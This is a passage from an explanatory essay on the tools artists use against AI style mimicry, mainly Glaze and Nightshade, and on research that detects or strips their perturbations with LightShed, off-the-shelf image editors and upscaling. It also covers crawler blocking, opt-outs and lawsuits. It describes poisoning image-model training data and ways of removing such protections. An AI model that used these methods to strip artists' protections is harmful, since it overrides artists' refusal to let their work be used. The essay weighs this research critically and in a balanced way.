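Shan had told Keegan that artists would "also win" if companies filtered out Nightshade images. On this view, a detectable perturbation is still useful as a do-not-train flag. But LightShed can remove the perturbation as well as detect it, so a developer doesn't have to discard the image.

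A cautious developer might discard protected images anyway. A few thousand images add little to a base model trained on hundreds of millions, and cleaning them could create legal trouble. Section 1201 of US copyright law prohibits circumventing technological measures that control access to copyrighted works. In their reply to IMPRESS, Shan and colleagues suggested that using Glaze probably counts as both an explicit opt-out and such a measure, although they called whether Section 1201 applies an open question. A developer that runs a detector would also struggle to argue that it didn't know an artist objected.

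The argument fails for style mimicry. A copyist who wants one artist's style needs that artist's pictures, and discarding the protected ones could leave nothing to train on. It also fails for developers that ignore artists' wishes, which are the kind Nightshade was meant to deter. If the only remaining benefit is to signal an objection, an opt-out request does that much faster and without altering the picture. Spawning, which was promoting its own opt-out scheme, reported that Glaze took 20 minutes per image on a fast laptop.

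### Ordinary image editors

By 2026, a copyist no longer needed a specialized tool to defeat some protections. Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, gave protected images to general-purpose image editors with a short plain-language instruction. These editors have learned what clean pictures look like, so they tend to remove a perturbation along with other noise. They weakened or defeated six protection schemes, and larger, newer models generally did better.

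Little of this evidence concerns art. Only one of the six schemes, Mist, is meant to prevent style mimicry. The other five are for watermarking images, tracing images used in training, or protecting against face manipulation. The study did not attack Glaze or Nightshade. Mist and Glaze both target the feature extractor, so Glaze may well have the same weakness, but that is an inference.

One of the two tests on Mist used 19 paintings by Van Gogh. A classifier ranked his style in its top three for 1.3% of copies made from the protected paintings, and for 74.6% of copies made after FLUX, an open image model, had cleaned the paintings. With INSIGHT, a specialized attack, the figure was 48.2%. But the classifier ranked Van Gogh first for only 4.1% of the copies made from the paintings FLUX had cleaned. The test also relied on a very famous painter and an automatic score, two weaknesses the Glaze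 team had criticized in IMPRESS.

The other test used photos of cats, so it measured whether a model could learn a subject rather than a style. In more than 80% of pairs, judges preferred copies made from photos cleaned by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, over copies made from unprotected photos. This suggests that GPT-4o was partly redrawing the photos, which is harmless for a cat but could erase the brushwork that someone copying a style wants. The judges rated copies made from photos cleaned by LightShed well below those from unprotected photos, and Pleimling and colleagues concluded that LightShed had failed to remove Mist. However, they found no significant difference between copies from unprotected photos and copies from protected photos that had not been cleaned, so LightShed may have damaged the photos instead.

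In both tests, the copyist still had to adapt a model to the artist's images. Some current models can copy a style without fine-tuning, from a reference image supplied with the prompt. To prevent this, a cloak would have to make the model misread the image immediately. The results with image editors suggest that cloaks may fail at this, because a model that returns a clean version of a protected picture has apparently read it despite the protection.

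Older evidence comes from PhotoGuard, a tool that tries to stop image models from editing a photo directly. Cao and colleagues compared edits of protected photos with edits of the unprotected originals, on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity was 0.41 with PhotoGuard intact, 0.49 after IMPRESS and 0.52 after ordinary compression. The researchers concluded that protections against direct editing were even more fragile than those against style mimicry. However, the gain in similarity is modest, and PhotoGuard's perturbations differ from Glaze's.

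### The disadvantage of moving first

Hönig and colleagues argue that better engineering can't solve the underlying problem, which is that the artist has to commit to a perturbation first and the copyist can respond later. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues had already described this problem for Fawkes. Hönig and colleagues add that a protection has to work for every artist and every training method, while a copyist needs only one method that works on one artist.

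The Glaze Project replied that security is an ongoing battle, and that antivirus software, firewalls and spam filters are useful without being future-proof. Artists can update Glaze and cloak their images again. The comparison works for new pictures, which matter if an artist's style is changing or a copyist wants the latest work. But it works badly for old ones, because an antivirus update protects a computer from then on, while a new version of Glaze does nothing for a picture that someone has already downloaded.

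The argument shows that no perturbation can be guaranteed to last, but not that anyone will bother to remove it. Zhao had hoped that the effort of removal would put off most copyists. Hönig and colleagues' results weaken that hope, because their best methods used only techniques that predated Glaze, so copyists never had to wait for new ones. Ordinary image-editing software reduces the skill required even further.

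Nightshade is somewhat different, because a later attack can clean an image but can't repair a model that has already trained on it. If a developer had trained a model on enough poisoned images in 2024, LightShed could not have repaired it in 2025, and the developer would have had to retrain the model or return to an earlier copy. A developer that saved the images in 2024 and waited to train on them could clean them first.

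The two groups also disagree about whether weak protection is better than none. Hönig and colleagues warn that artists who trust these tools may post work they would otherwise have kept offline. The Glaze Project says most artists understand the risk. Which side is right depends largely on whether the tools change what artists post. If the cloak fails, artists who would have posted anyway lose only some time and image quality, while those who posted because of Glaze have given copyists pictures they could not otherwise have had.

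## 2023 to 2026: what the tools have done for artists, and what else protects them

Artists kept downloading the tools while researchers were defeating them. Zhao counted 1.6 million downloads of Glaze by December 2023, according to Philstar's *Artists use technology vs. AI copycats* (2023). Nightshade passed 250,000 in its first five days, and Zhao admitted in an email quoted by The Week that he had underestimated the enthusiasm. In March 2025, Chicago magazine reported more than 5 million downloads for Glaze and more than 2 million for Nightshade. The University of Cambridge put the two together at almost nine million that June. The latest figure, from 2026, is over 13 million in more than 160 countries, according to the University of Chicago's *Is that song AI-generated?*

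Downloads are a poor measure of use. An artist who installs every new version on two computers counts many times, and someone who tries the program once and gives up still counts. Zheng told the University of Chicago's Big Brains podcast in 2024 that Glaze runs offline and that the lab never sees artists' data, so its makers can't easily tell how many pictures artists have cloaked. For Nightshade, the number of pictures matters more than the number of users, because poisoning one concept in a large base model could take thousands of images with the same false target. The 13 million downloads don't show whether artists have posted that many for any concept.

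### Why artists use the tools, and what they cost

Zhao said in Dang's *Protecting Artists from AI* that many artists write to him every day with messages such as "Now I can post my art again." His account is secondhand, and artists who gave up on the tools have less reason to write. Van Deun told Chicago magazine that she prefers Nightshade for her uploads because she expects it to have the larger effect. Karla Ortiz, who gave the lab her entire catalog for testing, asked at the 2022 town hall for a tool that would make AI models produce bananas when someone put her name in a prompt.

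Glaze can't do that for artists whose names base models already know. Greg Rutkowski, who has illustrated for Magic: The Gathering, learned from fans that people were using his name as a prompt, and then found fake works signed with it. Zhao told Big Brains that Midjourney had offered the painter Kelly McKernan's name as one of about 50 sample styles, and that within a year McKernan was struggling to pay rent.

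The tools are free, but they need a reasonably powerful computer. Fu, in a university profile of Shan, reported that many artists' machines couldn't run Glaze, so the lab built a web version, WebGlaze. Access has depended partly on invitations. Zhao took about 500 invitations to an artists' convention in October 2025, according to the Glaze Project's Bluesky account. Early users also had to ignore security warnings, because someone had anonymously added Glaze to a list of viruses and computers flagged it as malware.

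Glaze also damages the picture by leaving visible marks. The Glaze Project publishes advice on choosing an intensity that protects well but barely shows, but artists can't tell by looking how well a setting protects the picture. To check, they would have to fine-tune a model on the protected picture, as a copyist would, which takes a good graphics card and more computing than running Glaze.

### What an artist can know about one picture

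*How Well Is My Artwork Protected?*, by Kang, Park and colleagues (2026), measured how much protection varies from picture to picture. They used six protection methods, including PhotoGuard but not Glaze, at nine strengths each. They applied all 54 combinations to 300 artworks, from historical paintings to modern digital art, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on one protected artwork at a time. They then scored each result:

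$$s = \frac{S_o - S_p}{S_o - S_b}$$

Each $S$ is the average similarity in style between the artwork and a set of generated pictures. The pictures come from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected artwork for $S_o$, a model fine-tuned on the protected version for $S_p$, and the base model without fine-tuning for $S_b$. A score of 0 means the protection had no effect, and 1 means the copyist gained nothing from fine-tuning. If the similarities were 0.80, 0.64 and 0.40, the score would be 0.16 divided by 0.40, or 0.4.

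That is the study's lower threshold for its main style measure. Five raters looked at examples and picked the score at which about half of the copies had lost the style or were too distorted to use. This is a modest standard, because the other half are still usable and a copyist may need only one. The raters' choices ranged from 0.35 to 0.60.

The same setting protected artworks very unequally. Scores varied 1.6 to 1.9 times as much between artworks as between repeated training runs on the same artwork, so chance in training doesn't explain the differences. In one case, two artworks with similar texture and equally visible perturbations scored 0.95 and 0.02 under the same method. Artworks that were hard to protect with one method tended to be hard to protect with the others too, so switching tools may not help much.

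Kang and colleagues found that detailed texture made an artwork harder to protect when the size of the pixel changes was held constant. The Glaze team had warned that smooth work was harder, but its comparison was different. Glaze limits how visible the changes are, and a change that disappears in brushwork is obvious on flat color, so Glaze has less room to alter a smooth picture. Texture didn't fully explain which art was hard to protect. The hardest of the study's three collections had more flat designs and modern digital art than the WikiArt paintings, and it stayed the hardest after the researchers allowed for texture. Many of the artists who rely on Glaze make work of that kind.

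Kang and colleagues built a program called PATINA to predict the protection before anyone trains a model. It applies a short trial perturbation to the artwork and measures how image models respond. From this it predicts the score for all 54 combinations and recommends the weakest one that should reach the level of protection the artist wants. The process takes about 28% of the computing needed for one fine-tuning run.

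The researchers compared PATINA with a single setting for every artwork, at the same average visibility (an LPIPS of 0.15). The single setting left 17.8% of artworks below the lower threshold, while PATINA left 3.8%. Among the quarter of artworks that were hardest to protect, the figures were 48.4% and 3.0%. PATINA does better because it uses weaker perturbations on artworks that are easy to protect and stronger ones on those that are hard. At a stricter threshold, which required about 80% of copies to be unusable, 22.8% of artworks fell short even with PATINA and a higher visibility limit.

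Purification removed much of this benefit. After noisy upscaling, the best single method at maximum strength kept only 54% of artworks above the lower threshold. PATINA flagged 48% of artworks as probably unable to pass with any setting. Of those, 33% passed anyway, compared with 74% of the rest. The overall pass rate was therefore about 54%, the same as with the best single method, so against this attack PATINA mostly identifies pictures at risk and does little to protect more of them. The 54% figure may also be too high, because the score seems to use copies of the untouched artwork as its baseline. If so, any harm that upscaling does to the style counts as protection.

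The study used Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, all much older than current image models. Kang and colleagues note that newer image editors often get around protections designed for those older models. The study's percentages don't apply to Glaze, but the unevenness probably does. The Glaze team said that Glaze 2.1 varied considerably between styles and artists, but artists using Glaze today have no comparable warning.

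### Deterrence and false security

The makers' best argument for Nightshade is that it offers a collective form of copyright protection, as Zheng described it to Big Brains, even if it doesn't protect any particular picture. If enough pictures online are poisoned, developers have to scan everything they take or risk a damaged model, and at some point paying artists becomes cheaper. A developer that licenses its data avoids the risk. Zhao thought artists could also make use of their old portfolios. He expected developers to keep collecting fresh data for new models, so artists could replace the pictures on their websites with treated versions and wait for the next crawl.

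But a developer can also filter out the poison, and the argument works only if filtering costs more than a license. That is unlikely for the current version, because LightShed detects it almost perfectly. The *i1* experiment suggests that developers may also need fresh pictures less than Zhao assumed. Poisoning could still deter developers who don't know about the detectors or don't trust them, but large companies are the least likely to be among them.

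Nightshade's makers measured damage only in models they had trained or updated themselves. Damage to a commercial model would be difficult to show, because only the developer can check its training data, and it has little reason to publish an embarrassing result. An odd picture of a dog doesn't prove that a model was poisoned, since image models make mistakes anyway. Asked how companies such as Midjourney had reacted, Zhao said there was little public discussion.

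Companies have changed some of their conduct, but these changes have more obvious causes than Glaze and Nightshade. After a ChatGPT image model set off a craze for pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli in March 2025, OpenAI announced that it would block some requests for the styles of living artists. The University of Cambridge links this decision to the public argument about copyright that followed the craze. AI companies have also signed licensing deals, and *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives such deals as the likely reason some popular websites stopped barring AI crawlers. Those sites have large archives to sell, so they could negotiate without poisoning anything, which an individual illustrator can't do.

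The makers' accounts partly support Hönig and colleagues' warning that artists who trust the tools will post more. The messages to Zhao are from artists who started posting again, and Zheng told Big Brains that the tools give artists hope and allow them to keep posting, so the tools do seem to change some artists' behavior. That doesn't make the artists worse off overall, because posting is how illustrators find work, and many would accept some risk of mimicry to stay visible. But they can't weigh that risk sensibly without knowing how large it is, and the critics have the stronger case on its size.

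### Blocking crawlers

A perturbation is useful only after someone has copied the picture. Artists can also try to keep AI companies from copying it by blocking crawlers, the programs that download websites' contents. The usual method is robots.txt, a text file in which a site's owner lists the crawlers that should stay away, but crawlers can ignore it.

Liu and colleagues, including Zhao and Shan, surveyed 203 professional artists and found that 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Once they learned what it does, many wanted to use it, but most didn't trust AI companies to respect it. They also often have no way to add AI crawlers to the file.

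The artists' distrust was partly misplaced. The researchers set up their own websites and watched which crawlers obeyed. Seven of the eight AI crawlers they could judge complied, including those that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta use to collect training data. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner, ByteDance, did not. Sixteen other entries on the researchers' list either never visited the sites or had no crawler of their own. The results date from around 2024.

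Services such as Cloudflare, which sit between a website and its visitors, can block crawlers. Liu and colleagues found this stronger than robots.txt, but the services' lists of AI crawlers were incomplete. The services also couldn't stop Google from using a site for AI training, because Google has no separate crawler for that purpose. Its opt-out is only a name that site owners put in robots.txt.

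When blocking works, it has a large advantage over a cloak, because a developer can't purify a picture it never received, and the picture keeps its full quality. But blocking does almost nothing against style mimicry, because a copyist who wants 20 pictures can save them by hand in an ordinary browser, and fans may repost them on sites the artist doesn't control. A cloak stays in the picture when it is saved or reposted.

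Spawning's ai.txt is meant to be read when a developer downloads images for training. Some training sets, including LAION-5B, which Stability AI used, contain links to images rather than the images themselves, so developers have to download the pictures when they train. Artists can therefore use ai.txt to refuse permission years after a link was added to the set. They can't change a perturbation in this way once someone has saved the picture. But ai.txt depends on the developer's cooperation, and it does nothing about copies the developer already has.

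### Platforms, the law and withdrawal

Many artists show their work on portfolio sites, where the platform decides which crawlers to admit. DeviantArt was the first to propose a "NoAI" tag to mark pages that crawlers should not use for training. Liu and colleagues found the tag on only 17 of the 10,000 most popular websites in October 2024. By September 2026, ArtStation, another portfolio site, was taking action against AI art, though some artists thought there was an easier solution (Foley, 2026, *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*).

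A platform that refuses AI training by default covers every member at once, including those who have slow computers or have never heard of Glaze. Zhao cited the difficulty of reaching such artists as a reason for building Nightshade. A default also takes none of the artist's time and leaves no marks on the work. But unlike a cloak, it depends on the platform's goodwill. It is only a request unless the platform blocks crawlers or goes to court, and a later owner can reverse it.

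Zhao called opt-outs a "mirage of consent" on Big Brains, because companies can ignore them and artists have no technical way to prove that a model trained on a particular picture. Opt-outs may have more force in the European Union, where copyright law allows data mining unless the owner has reserved the right. Spawning argues that this makes ai.txt legally enforceable.

Lawsuits can cover pictures that developers took long ago, which perturbations can't protect, and a court can order compensation. Ortiz and two other artists filed a class action against Midjourney, Stability AI, DeviantArt and Runway AI in January 2023, and it was still pending more than two years later. Getty Images took Stability AI to the High Court in London, and Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025. Lawsuits are weaker against style mimicry. As legal analysts pointed out during the Ghibli craze, copyright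 protects specific works and not a style, so an artist may have no claim over a new picture that merely looks like theirs. Glaze was built for that case, and it is also the only option discussed here against a copyist whom the artist can't identify.

New laws could provide some of the protection that the tools don't. Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI copies of their voices. Zhao testified to the Illinois legislature in November 2023, and he told the Big Brains podcast that he would be glad if legal protection made Glaze and Nightshade unnecessary.

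Artists can also stop posting, or move their work to a members-only site. This is the most reliable protection for new work because it works even if purification improves or crawlers ignore instructions. But it can't recall old copies, and the artist loses an audience, which Glaze was supposed to preserve. With a predictor like PATINA, an artist could post the pictures that take protection well and keep the others for clients.

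### ETCH

In December 2025 the Glaze Project announced a nonprofit called ETCH (Ethical Technology and Computing for Humanity). Zhao is its president, and he and Zheng launched it publicly in April 2026. According to the University of Chicago, ETCH is a registered charity that funds research, builds tools and turns technical findings into advice for creative workers. In Lovelace's *Creators' hero unveils ethical tech venture in fight to preserve human creativity* (2026), Zhao said that ETCH's tools would always be free for individual creatives and that it was exploring corporate licensing to fund its work.

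ETCH's first product, Quicksilver, is a browser extension and Mac app that checks a song's audio for traces left by Suno and Udio, two AI music generators. The lab had found that close to half of the songs released each week were AI-generated, and that even professional musicians could barely tell which. Quicksilver helps listeners choose human work rather than altering training data. The lab has been considering something similar for art, and Zhao told Chicago magazine that his team was working on cryptographic proof that a person had made a given picture, which would remain useful even if every cloak failed.
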